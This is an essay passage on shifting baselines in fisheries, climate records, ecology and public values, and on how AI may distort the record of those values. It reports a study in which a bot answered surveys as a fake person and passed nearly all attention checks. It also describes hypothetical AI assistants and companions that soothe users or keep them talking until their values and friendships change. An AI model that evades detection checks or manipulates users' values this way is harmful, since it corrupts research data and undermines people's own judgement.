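Researchers can train a language model on millions of old pages and then question it. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides 18 models for the 13th to 21st centuries, together with the historical texts behind them. It is designed to test whether alignment methods can follow changing values, predict the next change, and cope with the feedback between human values and AI. The models have a weakness as reconstructions of the past, because the developers started from Llama 3, a modern model, and trained it further on text from each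 century. A model of the 1600s may therefore still draw on ideas from 2023.

Training from scratch avoids this. In 2025, a group led from the University of Zurich described Ranke-4B, a family of models trained only on text from before cut-off dates that range from 1913 to 1946. The 1913 model's training text predates the First World War, whereas a modern model asked to play an Edwardian has been trained on accounts of how the war ended. But this only works if the texts are dated accurately, since a 1950 introduction to an 1850 novel can bring later ideas into the training data. The examples that developers use to teach a model to answer questions can also introduce later ideas.

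Even a model whose training text is perfectly dated reproduces patterns in surviving text, not the opinions of a population. If newspapers printed ten articles against votes for women for every one in favour, the model may lean against votes for women too, whatever women thought. Weighting the training text towards neglected groups would help only where those groups left text. Asking the model the same question 1,000 times shows how much its answers vary, so the narrow margin of error would be meaningless as a measure of public opinion.

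A stricter test would be to train a model on text up to 1972 and compare its answers with that year's General Social Survey. If it predicted the averages but not the differences between men and women, researchers would know to distrust its estimates of those differences in 1930.

### When AI writes the record

Trawling depletes fish stocks without altering the old logbooks or the surveys used to estimate them. AI systems can come close to both rewriting the records of past public values and answering surveys in people's place. For *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (2025), Sean Westwood built a program that answers online questionnaires as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks that researchers use to catch bots and careless respondents. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 fake responses, at about five cents each,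 would have been enough to change the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

A few answers could tip those races because they were close, but moving a national average by ten points would take many more. Westwood showed what such a program can do but didn't measure how many already answer surveys. Undetected programs can do damage even without a plot, because people who earn money by completing surveys have a reason to use them.

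Some real participants also use AI to write their answers. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked people on the research recruitment site Prolific whether they had used AI for open-ended survey questions, and about a third said they had. The AI-written answers were more alike than those people had written before ChatGPT. Researchers studying values might mistake this similarity for growing agreement.

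If AI gives a share *c* of a survey's answers and agrees with a statement at rate *q*, while people agree at rate *p*, measured agreement will be (1 − *c*) × *p* + *c* × *q*. Suppose 40% of people agree in both 2021 and 2031, but AI gives none of the answers in 2021 and a tenth of them in 2031, when it agrees 70% of the time. Measured agreement will rise from 40% to 43% entirely because of the AI answers.

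AI answers can also hide a real change in a survey. Suppose the share of people who agree with a statement rises from 40% to 50%, but an AI trained on old surveys still agrees 40% of the time. If the AI gives three in ten of the survey's answers, the result will be 47% instead of 50%. A developer who used that result to set an alignment target would be relying partly on values that some people no longer held.

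Some researchers create artificial respondents openly, to save money or to reach people who don't answer surveys. *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans to simulate each person. The simulations predicted answers to the General Social Survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If participants repeated 80% of their answers, for example, the simulations would match 68%. This accuracy is impressive, but it required long interviews with living people, and an interview in 2024 can't recover what somebody thought in 2004.

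Without interviews, the results are less reliable. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT only a demographic and political description of each respondent. Its average answers were close to those of a real survey, but they varied less than real answers do, and the same prompt gave different results three months apart. In a series built this way, an update to ChatGPT could look like a change in public values.

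The same problem affects letters and other texts. Liang and colleagues (2025) estimated that by late 2024, AI had helped write about 18% of the text in complaints that American consumers sent to a financial regulator. Their method estimates the share across a large collection but can't reliably identify individual complaints, so a future historian couldn't just remove the affected ones. A complaint written with AI's help may still express what its sender wanted to say, but its wording and reasons are weaker evidence of how the sender thought.

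### What to archive now

Survey organisations should keep every anonymised answer as well as the published percentages, because later researchers may need to reweight groups or remove suspicious responses. The file should include the questions' exact wording in each language, their order, how people were recruited and how many refused. McClenachan could date some of her photographs only because a boat's name was visible, and the Galápagos researchers had no record of how photographers chose the fish.

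Online surveys also need a second source of answers that AI can't easily enter. Interviewers could question a random part of the sample in person, at addresses chosen from an official list, while the rest answer online. Using both methods in the same year would let researchers convert between their results, just as fishing with two ships does, and a sudden widening of the gap between them would be a warning of AI answers. In-person interviews are expensive, and they may make people less candid on sensitive subjects, so the gap will never reflect AI answers alone.

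Libraries should save dated copies of texts now and compute a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. If several independent institutions publish the codes, nobody can later change a document unnoticed. A hash can't show that a person wrote the text, so archivists should also ask donors whether they used AI, and keep any drafts or handwritten originals. Archivists should also seek out people whom letters and books tend to miss, for instance by recording conversations, and let these people keep sensitive material closed for decades.

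The AI systems belong in the archive too. Developers could deposit old versions, or at least let researchers put the same survey questions to each version on a recorded date. Suppose the archive shows that the AI systems of 2031 agreed with a statement 70% of the time, and researchers estimate that AI gave between 5% and 15% of the answers to a survey in which 43% of answers agreed. They could then work out that between 38% and 42% of people agreed. Without the archived models, they would have to guess both how often the AI systems agreed and what share of the answers came from AI.

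## Deciding when to revise a baseline

Even a well-documented baseline can go out of date, and people who never update it may aim for a state that can't return. But if they update it every time conditions change, comparisons against it will no longer show the change.

Fisheries have had both problems. *Incorporating Climate Change Impacts Within Harvest Strategies* (Bessell-Browne, Punt and colleagues, 2025) describes several Australian species that have fallen below the minimum their managers set. Managers have banned targeted fishing of some for over 15 years, with no evidence of recovery. The fisheries scientists Pauly described had the opposite problem, because each generation replaced the baseline without deciding to.

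### Two baselines for the weather

The World Meteorological Organization keeps both a fixed baseline and a moving one. The fixed baseline is a reference period that stays the same however conditions change. The organization updates the moving baseline on a schedule so that it stays close to the present.

The World Meteorological Organization's "normals" are 30-year averages of temperature, rainfall and other conditions. People use them both to judge whether recent weather is unusual and to predict a place's likely weather. In a warming climate, one average can't serve both purposes well, because an old average that is a good benchmark tends to underestimate how warm next summer will be.

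Until 2015, the standard climate normals covered periods that didn't overlap, such as 1931–1960 and 1961–1990. That year, WMO's members agreed to update the normals every decade but keep 1961–1990 as a fixed reference for long-term change. The 1991–2020 normals have since replaced those for 1981–2010. WMO's *Updated 30-year reference period reflects changing climate* (2021) explains that forecasts of peak energy demand and advice on which crops to plant need recent averages. According to PreventionWeb's *Scientists urge more frequent updates*, the proposal behind the decision was to keep the fixed period until there is "a compelling scientific case for changing it".

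TEXMIN's *Change of reference period for climate data* reports that January 2021 was 0.43°C warmer than the 1981–2010 normal but only 0.24°C warmer than the 1991–2020 normal. Updating the baseline therefore reduced the month's anomaly by 44%.

Because the two normals share the years 1991–2010, the whole difference of 0.19°C comes from replacing 1981–1990 with 2011–2020. Each of those decades makes up a third of its normal, so Januaries must have been 3 × 0.19, or 0.57°C, warmer in the later decade than in the earlier.

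A moving baseline can hide steady warming indefinitely, just as people's short memory for the weather can. If the temperature rises by 0.027°C a year, the anomaly is 0.42°C in the first year after an update and 0.66°C in the tenth. The next update brings it back to 0.42°C. Against a fixed 1961–1990 baseline, the anomaly would grow by 0.27°C every decade.

Using two baselines can also confuse people. In Stockholm University's *SMHI revised definition of the climatological normal*, Nina Kirchner and Alasdair Skelton warn that the new normals make climate change harder to explain. Communicators have to make clear that the 1.5°C goal is measured from 1850–1900, not from any normal. Every published anomaly therefore needs a label giving its baseline.

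### What the sea would hold without fishing

Fisheries scientists compare a stock with its unfished biomass, or B0, which is the weight of spawning fish there would be if nobody had fished. Traditionally, B0 is a fixed figure, called static B0, estimated from conditions before fishing began. In Australia's southeastern fishery, managers usually aim to keep a stock at 48% of B0. They reduce the fishing rate if the stock falls below 35%, and the recommended catch is zero below 20%.

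Static B0 assumes that the sea could still support as many fish as it once did. Dynamic B0 is an estimate of how many fish there would be today if nobody had ever fished but everything else had happened as it did. *Implementation of dynamic reference points and harvest strategies* explains how to calculate it (Penney, Bessell-Browne and colleagues, 2024). Scientists first fit a model to the stock's history, then run it again without any catches, keeping each year's chance variation in the number of young fish.

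Suppose the model predicts that a fished stock will produce 80 million young in a certain year, but bad luck halves that to 40 million. The second run, which leaves out fishing, applies the same halving, so a stock that would normally have produced 100 million young produces 50 million. The model repeats this for every year and adds up the fish that would have survived.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a fishery stays open. Suppose a stock has a static B0 of 100 units, a dynamic B0 of 50 (the amount there would be now without fishing), and a current size of 18. The stock is at 18% of static B0, which is below the limit, but at 36% of dynamic B0, which is high enough for fishing at the full rate. In the model, 50 of the 82 missing units are due to the environment and 32 to fishing.

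Dynamic B0 resembles the reference model in restoration and has the same weakness, because nobody can observe the same sea unfished. The calculation also assumes that fishing doesn't affect the yearly variation in how many young fish survive. If boats had taken the oldest females, whose eggs might survive best, fishing would make young fish scarcer, but the calculation would count the decline as environmental. Managers would then lower the baseline because of damage that fishing had done.

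Penney and colleagues tested the fixed and dynamic versions in simulations of stocks whose productivity changed over time. Rules using dynamic B0 gave slightly larger and steadier catches and fewer closures, but left fewer fish in the sea. For three southeastern species, the fixed rule kept stocks above the fixed limit and at the target set relative to dynamic B0. The dynamic rule let stocks fall below the fixed limit. They also didn't reach the dynamic target, because the simulated assessments misjudged stock size. A rule that is more realistic in principle can therefore do worse when scientists apply it with imperfect data.

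One compromise is to let the target move but keep the limit fixed, so that managers can accept a smaller stock without letting it shrink indefinitely. Penney and colleagues tested such rules, and Neubauer (2025) explored the same idea in New Zealand. Penney and colleagues also recommend that full stock assessments routinely report stock status against both static and dynamic B0.

### Why a lower baseline can mean more fishing

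Lowering the population target for a struggling fish stock can allow people to catch more. *Unintended consequences of climate-adaptive fisheries management targets* (Szuwalski, Hollowed and colleagues, 2023) demonstrates this with a simulated stock. The sea can support 1,000 units of fish at first, but only 500 after 50 years. The target is set at half the capacity, so managers must decide whether to keep it at 500, based on the old capacity, or lower it to 250, based on the new one.

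At or above the target, boats may take 12.5% of the stock each year. Below it, the permitted rate is 12.5% × (*s* − 0.2)/0.8, where *s* is the stock divided by the target, and fishing stops when *s* drops to 0.2. Suppose the stock is at 400 when the managers decide. The equations give these results:

| | Target stays at 500 | Target falls to 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted fishing rate | 9.4% | 12.5% |
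| Catch in the first year | 37.5 | 50 |
| Stock in the long run | 346 | 250 |
| Yearly catch in the long run | 26.6 | 31.3 |

The stock counts as depleted under the old target, so managers reduce fishing, but it counts as plentiful under the new, lower target, so they allow the full rate. In the long run, the lower target yields 17% more catch but leaves 28% fewer fish.

Szuwalski and colleagues found a similar pattern when they projected 539 real fish and shellfish populations, with the sea's capacity for each rising or falling by about half. For the declining populations, adapting the targets gave 10% more catch than keeping the old ones but left the populations 34% smaller. For snow crab in the eastern Bering Sea, the gain in catch was temporary. Adapted targets gave 19% more catch in the 2030s, but from 2050 the old targets gave 10% more catch and left 28% more crab in the sea.

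These projections don't prove that the old target is always better. A community that depends on fishing for food may prefer the larger catch. Szuwalski and colleagues suggest keeping existing targets as an initial default, but concede that those targets may then no longer match what a stock can produce.

### Jackass morwong

Australian managers had to decide whether to revise the baseline for the eastern stock of jackass morwong, a fish that trawlers have landed since the early twentieth century. In 2009, scientists considered a model in which the stock had become permanently less productive. It fitted the data better than the standard model, but the scientists rejected it because they wanted more evidence. In October 2011 they accepted a similar model, which dated the change to 1988. Sally Wayte justified the decision in that year's assessment and discussed its consequences for management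 in a 2013 paper.

The new baseline was the unfished level that the sea could support from 1988 onwards, which scientists later estimated to be 70% below the original. Day, Bessell-Browne and Curin Osorio (2021), in *Eastern Jackass Morwong (Nemadactylus macropterus) stock assessment*, give the history:

| Assessment | Baseline | Stock as a share of baseline | Recommended yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|
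| 2008 | Original unfished level | 19% | 0 tonnes |
| 2009 | Original unfished level | 24% | 143 tonnes |
| 2010 | Original unfished level | 26% | 228 tonnes |
| 2011 | 1988 level | 35% | 358 tonnes |
| 2015 | 1988 level | 37% | 314 tonnes |
| 2018 | 1988 level | 35% | 261 tonnes |
| 2021 | 1988 level | 15% | 0 tonnes |

For ten years the stock appeared to be steady and comfortably above the limit, but it then turned out to be well below it. Using the 2018 assessment, Penney and colleagues calculated that the stock in 2017 was at 8% of its unfished level. The recommended catch rose by 57% when the baseline changed, but would have been zero under the old baseline.

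Scientists seem to have been right that something other than fishing was harming the stock. Penney and colleagues found strong evidence for this. The scientists' mistake was to treat the change as a single step. If productivity had dropped once and then levelled off, the number of young fish should have been above the new, lower average in some years and below it in others. Day and colleagues instead estimated that it was below that average in all twelve years from 2004 to 2015. If each year had an even and independent chance of being above or below, this would happen about once in 4,000 times. The true odds are less extreme because one bad year can make the next more likely. But Day and colleagues also concluded that a sudden step was not the best explanation.

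The higher recommendations can't explain the whole decline, because boats often caught less than they were allowed. Landings of the eastern stock averaged about 300 tonnes a year in 2010–2014 and under 150 tonnes from 2015. Even so, Day and colleagues estimate that fishing was above its target rate in 27 of the last 30 years. If young fish remain scarce, a yearly catch of about 100 tonnes would only just let the stock recover to the limit.

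Managers can also make the opposite mistake. Bessell-Browne and colleagues describe how scientists accepted that the Iberian sardine stock had shifted to lower productivity, but then many young fish survived for a period. In both cases, they had taken a run of recent years as a guide to the long-term future.

### Northern cod

Canada revised its standard for northern cod, off Newfoundland and Labrador, because of new evidence about the past. The stock had collapsed by 1992, when the government closed the commercial fishery. In 2023 it was still below its limit reference point, the level below which a stock is suffering serious harm. Fisheries and Oceans Canada was preparing a rebuilding plan, according to its *Terms of Reference* for a scientific review that October.

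The review extended the start of the stock model from 1983 back to 1954 and added data on capelin, a small fish that cod eat. It also set a new limit at 40% of the stock size that would give the largest sustainable catch. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Science Advisory Report 2024/046* (2024), the stock was 16% above this limit in 2021, with a 29% chance that it was below.

Most of the improvement came from the new limit. In a later assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada explained that estimates of the stock since 1983 had hardly changed, but the old limit was about 40% higher than the new one. The stock was 16% above the new limit, which put it about 17% below the old one (1.16/1.4 ≈ 0.83). The change was significant because the law requires a rebuilding plan only when a stock is at or below its limit, as the Northern Cod Working Group (2023) noted.

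Some supporters of the change had a stake in it. The fishers' union, FFAW-Unifor, wrote in *Turning the Tide* (2023) that it had campaigned for a new model and limit for several years. NTV's *Advocates ‘cautiously optimistic’ as DFO moves northern cod stock* reported that the head of Canada's largest cod processor was hopeful about further rebuilding and that the provincial government was pleased to have helped develop the model. But the conservation group Oceana Canada (2023) also found the update encouraging, so support was not limited to people who would profit from more fishing.

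In spring 2024, Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2024) estimated that the stock was about 20% above the new limit, with a 22% chance of being below it. That June the government ended the 32-year moratorium and allowed a commercial catch of 18,000 tonnes. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) put the stock at twice the limit, with a range of 1.2 to 3.3 times.

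Such a large rise in one year is probably partly due to a revised estimate, as the department found that its model tended to underestimate the spawning stock. If the old limit were still 40% higher than the new one, the central estimate would exceed the old limit by about 43%, but the bottom of the range would be below it.

Cod has so far done better than morwong since their baselines were revised. But the cod fishery had reopened less than a year before the 2025 assessment, which is too soon to show that lowering the limit was harmless. The two baselines were also revised for different reasons. Scientists lowered their expectations for the morwong stock because they decided that the sea itself had changed. They recalculated the cod standard because they had learned more about earlier decades, much as climate scientists revise estimates of nineteenth-century temperatures. The cod limit fell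 as a result, so a longer record doesn't always lead to a stricter standard.

### Who gains when a baseline assumes decline

A baseline can also be a forecast, and someone who profits from a gloomy forecast has a reason to argue for one. Under a biodiversity offset scheme, a developer may destroy habitat in one place after paying to protect or improve habitat elsewhere. These schemes usually promise "no net loss", but Maron, Bull and colleagues (2015), in *Locking in loss*, ask what the loss is measured against. To calculate an offset's benefit, regulators need a crediting baseline, which is an assumption about what would have happened without the offset.

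Suppose a developer wants to clear 100 hectares of woodland and offers to protect another 1,000 hectares. Regulators assume that 10% of the second woodland would otherwise disappear, so they credit the developer with saving 100 hectares and approve the deal. The region goes from 1,100 hectares of woodland to 1,000. This counts as no net loss because the region was expected to fall to 1,000 anyway.

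If only 2% of the second woodland was really at risk, the region would have kept 1,080 hectares without the deal, 80 more than it has now. The assumed decline has become real, as the economist David Pannell warns in *Environmental offsets 5 setting the baseline* (Pannell Discussions, 2025): "whatever is assumed will become the reality".

South Australia's scheme aims for benefits 10% greater than the damage. Pannell hopes this will prevent long-term decline if the rest of the scheme is sound, but a 10% margin can't make up for a badly exaggerated baseline. In the example, the developer would have to protect 1,100 hectares instead of 1,000, but would actually save 22 hectares in exchange for clearing 100.

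In *Locking in loss*, Maron and colleagues found that Australian offset schemes almost always used declining baselines, and concluded that this risks making biodiversity loss worse. The finding doesn't show that anyone chose the baselines for profit, but developers and landowners both have an incentive to assume a steeper decline, because it lets the developer protect less land and the landowner sell more credits for the same woodland.

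### A procedure for public values

These sources do not discuss public values, so this procedure is an inference from them. Researchers would report each result against both a fixed baseline and a moving one, and revise the fixed one only for a stated cause that others can test. Someone who doesn't benefit from the answer would decide whether to revise it.

In a hypothetical survey, adults report every two years whether they think it is important to form their own opinion before asking for advice. The fixed baseline is the average for 2016, 2018 and 2020, when 71%, 69% and 70% agreed. The moving baseline is the average of the three previous surveys.

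| Year (all figures invented) | Share who agree | Difference from fixed baseline (70%) | Moving baseline | Difference from moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 70% | 0 | 70.0% | 0 |
| 2024 | 68% | −2 | 69.7% | −1.7 |
| 2026 | 65% | −5 | 69.3% | −4.3 |
| 2028 | 62% | −8 | 67.7% | −5.7 |
| 2030 | 59% | −11 | 65.0% | −6 |
| 2032 | 56% | −14 | 62.0% | −6 |
| 2034 | 53% | −17 | 59.0% | −6 |

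Agreement was still falling by three points every two years, and by 2034 it was 17 points below its original level, but someone who saw only the last column would think the situation had been stable since 2030. A government that had promised to investigate any ten-point drop would act in 2030 if it used the fixed baseline, but with the moving one it would never act, like the regulator who never closes the fishery.

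The moving baseline is still useful because it shows whether a change is continuing. If agreement stayed at 53% after 2034, the difference from the moving baseline would shrink to 3 points, then 1, then 0, while the difference from the fixed baseline would stay at 17. A teacher planning a lesson on independent thinking also needs to know what pupils believe now, just as an energy company needs recent temperatures.

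Suppose that in 2030 an AI developer asks the survey organisation to replace the fixed baseline with the average of the last three surveys, which is 62%. The developer argues that people have permanently adjusted to always having advice available, so the old level is out of reach. The reported drop for 2030 would then be 3 points instead of 11.

This is the morwong argument, and the organisation can test it in the same way. If people had adjusted once, later answers should vary around 62%. Instead, they fall to 56% and then 53%, so the claim fails. The organisation should therefore agree in advance which results would count against a revision, and keep using the original baseline until it has them.

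The organisation should also revise a baseline to correct for a change in survey method, but only by the size of the error. Suppose the survey moved from interviews to an online form in 2024, and a test of both methods shows that people are 2 points less likely to agree online. The organisation should then lower the fixed baseline from 70% to 68%, which reduces the drop by 2034 from 17 points to 15.

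Requiring proof of the cause before revising a baseline would be too strict. Klaer (2015) notes that the question of whether a stock has become less productive often arises when it stays at a historic low despite managers' efforts. Many people consulted by Penney and colleagues wanted irrefutable proof that something other than fishing was responsible. Penney and colleagues replied that scientists will probably never identify the exact mechanism for long-lived fish that trawlers catch near the seabed. The causes of a change in values are at least as hard to isolate. A reasonable standard is that the proposed cause should explain the timing and size of the change better than the alternatives, and should predict something that hasn't happened yet.

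The developer in the example has an interest in moving the baseline towards what its users think now, because that shrinks the company's apparent effect on them. If developers use the same figures to set an alignment target, their systems will also seem closer to what the public wants. The developer should be able to submit evidence, as the cod fishers' union did, but it shouldn't choose the baseline or appoint the people who do.

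Like developers, an advocacy group that raises money by warning about AI has a stake in the baseline, because it benefits when the change looks large. Penney and colleagues found that representatives of environmental groups and government departments were generally reluctant to blame the environment for a fish stock's decline and preferred to blame fishing. A panel deciding on a survey baseline could guard against both kinds of bias by judging the reasons for a revision before it learns how much the revision would change the result. It should also publish the old series alongside the new one, so that anyone who disagrees can keep using the original baseline.

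## When a departure from the baseline is a loss

A panel could follow this procedure perfectly and find a 17-point fall in the share of people who think it important to form their own opinion before asking for advice, without showing that anyone should regret the change. Fisheries scientists seldom have to argue that a smaller stock is worse, because nearly everyone who uses the sea wants fish in it. Changes in values are harder to judge, and there are four serious objections to treating them like a decline in fish stocks.

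### Judging a change with changed values

A person who calls a change in values a loss, unlike someone counting cod, has to judge the change by the values of her own time. If those values have drifted, she will tend to approve of the drift. As a change spreads, fewer people remain who could see it as a loss.

Technology can bring about this kind of change. In 2013 Google introduced Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera. Kudina and Verbeek (2019), in *Ethics from Within*, studied online discussions of the device to find out how people were giving privacy new meanings. Google had promised wearers control over their own information, but this didn't help the people around them, who couldn't tell when the glasses were recording. People became suspicious of wearers in cinemas, in gym locker rooms and on dates. The device also helped to change the idea of privacy they were judging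 it by. They began to describe privacy in other ways, for example as the courtesy of strangers ignoring one another in public.

*Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022) explains such cases by drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey. It defines values as tools for evaluation that people carry over from earlier experience and partly share. A new technology creates a situation that feels wrong before anyone can say why. People try to work out what is at stake and test a solution, and they may revise their values in the process. This process has three possible results. The last column of the table is an inference about surveys.

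| Kind of change | What happens | Example | How a survey might miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value dynamism | People reinterpret a value for a particular case | Privacy near someone wearing Google Glass | Answers about privacy in general stay the same |
| Value adaptation | The new interpretation spreads to other cases | The "right to be forgotten" online | Privacy seems as important as before, but the word means something else |
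| Value emergence | People develop a value because the existing ones don't fit | Sustainability | No earlier survey asked about it |

The categories overlap, and van de Poel and Kudina acknowledge that the right to be forgotten could be an example of any of the three. The right looked new when it entered European law in 2014, although Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act had allowed people to leave some criminal convictions behind since 1974. Researchers could therefore describe it as a new value or as an old one applied to the internet.

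The best reply to the objection is that people's values rarely all change at once. A woman who no longer minds cameras may still object to blackmail, and she can use that objection to judge what the cameras lead to. Van de Poel and Kudina add that whether a revised value solves the original problem depends largely on the external world. If a school fires a teacher over an old Facebook photo that shows alcohol bottles, redefining privacy won't give her the job back.

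This reply has a weakness. In Dewey's account, unease prompts people to re-examine their values, but unease can fade either because people have solved the problem or because they have got used to it. A philosopher writing for the Prindle Institute expected less concern about Spectacles, a later pair of camera glasses, than about Google Glass. She left open whether this would be for morally relevant reasons or from growing "comfort with being monitored". Researchers could investigate by checking what each device records, who can see the recordings and whether bystanders can tell they are being recorded. They could do this without first agreeing on how much privacy people should have.

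### Moral progress

A survey of white colonists in the British Caribbean in 1800 would probably have found strong support for slavery. Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish slavery in most of the empire, and hardly anyone today would call the change in values since 1800 a loss. Moving away from a moral baseline can be one of the best things a society does, so distance from the baseline can't be a measure of harm.

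This objection is right, so we can't simply assume that drift is bad. Fewer fish isn't always worse either, since divers in the Caribbean kill invasive lionfish to protect native species. But a baseline still helps establish what changed. *Understanding value change* (2022) separates descriptive accounts of how values change from normative ones, using the contraceptive pill and its alleged effect on sexual morality as an example. A historian might show that the pill made people more accepting of sex before marriage, and leave open whether they were right to be.

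People also need a record of earlier values to recognise progress. Someone who doesn't know how respectable slavery once was can't learn how abolitionists changed people's minds, and may be slow to notice if tolerance of forced labour returns.

A change is not progress just because people now approve of it. By that standard, almost any history looks like progress. Suppose a population's position on some moral scale moves one unit up or down at random in each generation. The typical distance between its present position and its position *n* generations ago is √*n*, which is 1 unit for one generation, 2 for four and 3 for nine. If people take their own position as correct, their ancestors will usually seem more mistaken the further back they look. History will appear to have been moving towards present values, even though each change was random. Nine generations later, their descendants will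 see the same pattern and consider today's values mistaken.

The case for abolition doesn't depend on modern approval. Enslaved people rebelled, escaped and described their suffering at the time, and slaveholders would not have agreed to trade places with them. A survey of white colonists would have been a poor moral guide and a poor record of public values, because it left out most of the population. A change in values in the AI era would have a similar claim to be progress if its defenders could give reasons that people with the older values would have to take seriously.

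### When people endorse the change

Unlike cod, which can't approve of their own decline, people can approve of a change in their values, and they have an authority over those values that no scientist has. Suppose a woman comes to care less about privacy, thinks it over and is content with the change. An expert who calls this a loss overrules her on a subject where her judgement should count most.

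One reply is that the change may have caused her approval. In *Distinguishing regeneration from degradation in coral ecosystems*, Jones (2021) compares shifting baselines to what economists call adaptive preferences, in which people living in apparently deprived conditions rate their quality of life surprisingly highly. Alice, whose AI assistant soothed her until she was happy to eat badly, would endorse her new values without hesitation.

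However, an expert could use this reply to dismiss any opinion he disliked, so he needs evidence besides his own disapproval. Suppose a town closes its only park and, some years later, most residents say they don't care for parks. If many of them use a new park when it opens, they had probably lowered their expectations. If they stay away, the expert should consider that they may really not care for parks.

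Individual endorsement also can't settle questions about a whole population. American support for laws against interracial marriage fell as younger adults replaced older ones. Few individuals had changed their minds, so few could endorse the shift as a change in their own views. People also live with the effects of each other's values. If most of a woman's friends come to prefer talking to an AI, she has fewer people to call, whatever she thinks about it.

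### Values without an untouched state

Values have no equivalent of the unfished sea, because without AI's influence they would still be the product of other influences. If this objection is right, a change from one influenced state to another can't be damage.

A departure from a baseline can be a loss even if people shaped that baseline. Ecologists can tell when a flower-rich hay meadow is deteriorating, even though farmers created it. Mercury from a factory can still harm a river that has always carried mud from ploughed fields. To study what AI has done to people's values, researchers need a clear description of the earlier state of those values, but that state doesn't have to be free of influence.

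The objection does defeat the common complaint that AI is harmful simply because it influences people, since good teachers influence people too. A critic has to say what makes a particular influence worse than a teacher's, for instance that users don't know about it, or that one company exerts it on hundreds of millions of people.

### Coral reefs need a value judgement too

All four objections contrast values, which are a matter of judgement, with ecology, which is supposed to be a matter of fact. But philosophers of science who study coral reefs have argued that ecological baselines depend on judgement too.

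Seaweed and other algae can take over a coral reef, for example after warm water bleaches the coral or pollution adds nutrients. Ecologists treat this as a classic example of degradation. Jones argues that the facts alone don't support that label. A baseline consists of a desirable state, some measurable characteristics that represent it, and a scale in space and time. Someone has to choose each of these, and different choices can lead to opposite conclusions about the same reef.

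| What the baseline focuses on | How a change from coral to algae looks |
|---|---|
| Coral cover, or habitat for tropical fish | Severe degradation |
| Hardy invertebrates that can live on both kinds of reef | Less degradation |
| Large seaweeds | No degradation, or even recovery |

Learning more about the past doesn't remove the choice. Some algal reefs formed without any human interference. Large predators, where people haven't fished them out, eat the fish that graze on algae, so some reefs may have had more algae before human disturbance than many coral reefs have now. Jones and Cuypers (2025), in *Marine constraints as philosophical opportunities*, point out that sponges or microbes dominated some reefs long before humans existed. Those reefs don't support the organisms people tend to care about, so scientists often don't regard them as normal or desirable.

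Near Japan, warming water has allowed reef fish to move north into kelp forests. The fish eat the kelp, which makes room for coral to follow. Jones and Cuypers observe that one could call this a refuge for a threatened ecosystem or an invasion that destroys another. Biologists could agree on what is happening to the fish and kelp and still disagree about which description to use.

Coral reefs protect coasts, support fishing and tourism, and house many species. These are reasons to prefer some baselines over others, and Jones does not conclude that all baselines are equally good. In Jones's *Understanding the Role of Value in Coral Reef Science*, the aim of coral science is the flourishing of a range of living systems. This aim gives scientists a standard other than resemblance to the past.

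So fish and values differ less than they first seem to. In both cases, people must decide which features of an earlier state matter, and the facts limit that decision without settling it. Reef scientists' standards can also shift. *Shifting Baselines in Coral Conservation* (2019) reports that these scientists realised the reef they now regard as healthy would once have been considered depleted.

The remaining difference is one of degree, but it is large. A scientist who prefers coral and a colleague who prefers seaweed can agree that coral cover has fallen from 50% to 10%. Two people who disagree about whether society has become less fair may also disagree about what fairness is, in which case they can't agree on a measurement. Unlike a reef, AI systems can also talk to the people who are judging them and write part of the record those people consult.

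### An example: AI companions

Some tests of whether a change is a loss don't use the past as the standard. Applying them to a single case shows how they work and where they fail. AI companions are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. Suppose the share of adults who think a companion can replace close friends rises from 15% in 2026 to 45% in 2036, and good experiments show that using companions caused most of the increase. All figures in this example are invented.

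The change may look sad by the standards of 2026 and like the end of a prejudice by those of 2036, but neither reaction does much to show whether it is a loss.

### Harm that outlasts the complaints

One test is whether a harm continues after people stop remarking on it. Moore and colleagues found that unusual weather still lowered people's mood years after they had stopped commenting on it. To apply this test to AI companions, researchers would need a measure of harm that doesn't depend on what people think of companions.

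Researchers might ask people whether they have too few friends, and separately whether they know anyone who would collect them from hospital after an operation. If the share who say they have too few friends fell from 30% to 12% over ten years, while the share with nobody to collect them rose from 10% to 18%, people would be complaining less as the problem got worse. That would be good evidence of a loss they had stopped noticing, provided that companions caused the rise and not something else, such as more people living alone.

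Choosing the measure is difficult. Mood worked for the weather but would be a poor choice here, because a cheerful companion may lift someone's mood whether or not she has friends. The hospital question could also lose its meaning, because by 2036 many people might take a driverless taxi home and no longer need a friend to take them, although they might still want one to.

The test can also miss losses to non-users. When a man spends his evenings with an AI companion, the person harmed may be the old friend he no longer visits. Researchers who survey only users would not find this harm.

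If a thorough search finds no lasting harm, the test can't settle whether anything of value has been lost. A person who has never had a close friend could be healthy, cheerful and well looked after, and still be missing something good. Deciding whether she is requires a view about the worth of friendship, which no measure of harm can supply.

### Knowing how the change came about

Another test is whether people would still endorse their new values if they knew what had caused them. This leaves people with authority over their own values. To run the test, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of a group of users an accurate account of how the company trained its companion to keep people talking, and of how users in earlier experiments came to see their friends less often. They would then ask the whole group whether they were happy with their present view of friendship.

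If 70% of the users who had not read the account said yes, but only 40% of those who had read it did, then about three in ten users would approve only if they did not know the cause. The company could hardly claim that those people had freely chosen their new values.

Abolition does well on this test. Sermons, pamphlets and the testimony of formerly enslaved people turned the British public against slavery. Learning this gives people no reason to reconsider their opposition to slavery, and it may make them more confident, because much of what persuaded the public was evidence about slavery itself.

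A poor origin doesn't make a value wrong. Someone might start giving to charity to impress a date, realise this years later, and rightly keep giving. If people withdraw their approval after reading about the company's methods, this shows that they object to how it influenced them, but not that human friends are better.

Continued approval also doesn't prove that the change was good. The 40% who remain happy are judging the account by values the companion may have helped form. Their earlier selves might have been horrified by it. When the earlier and later selves disagree, the test gives no reason to prefer either.

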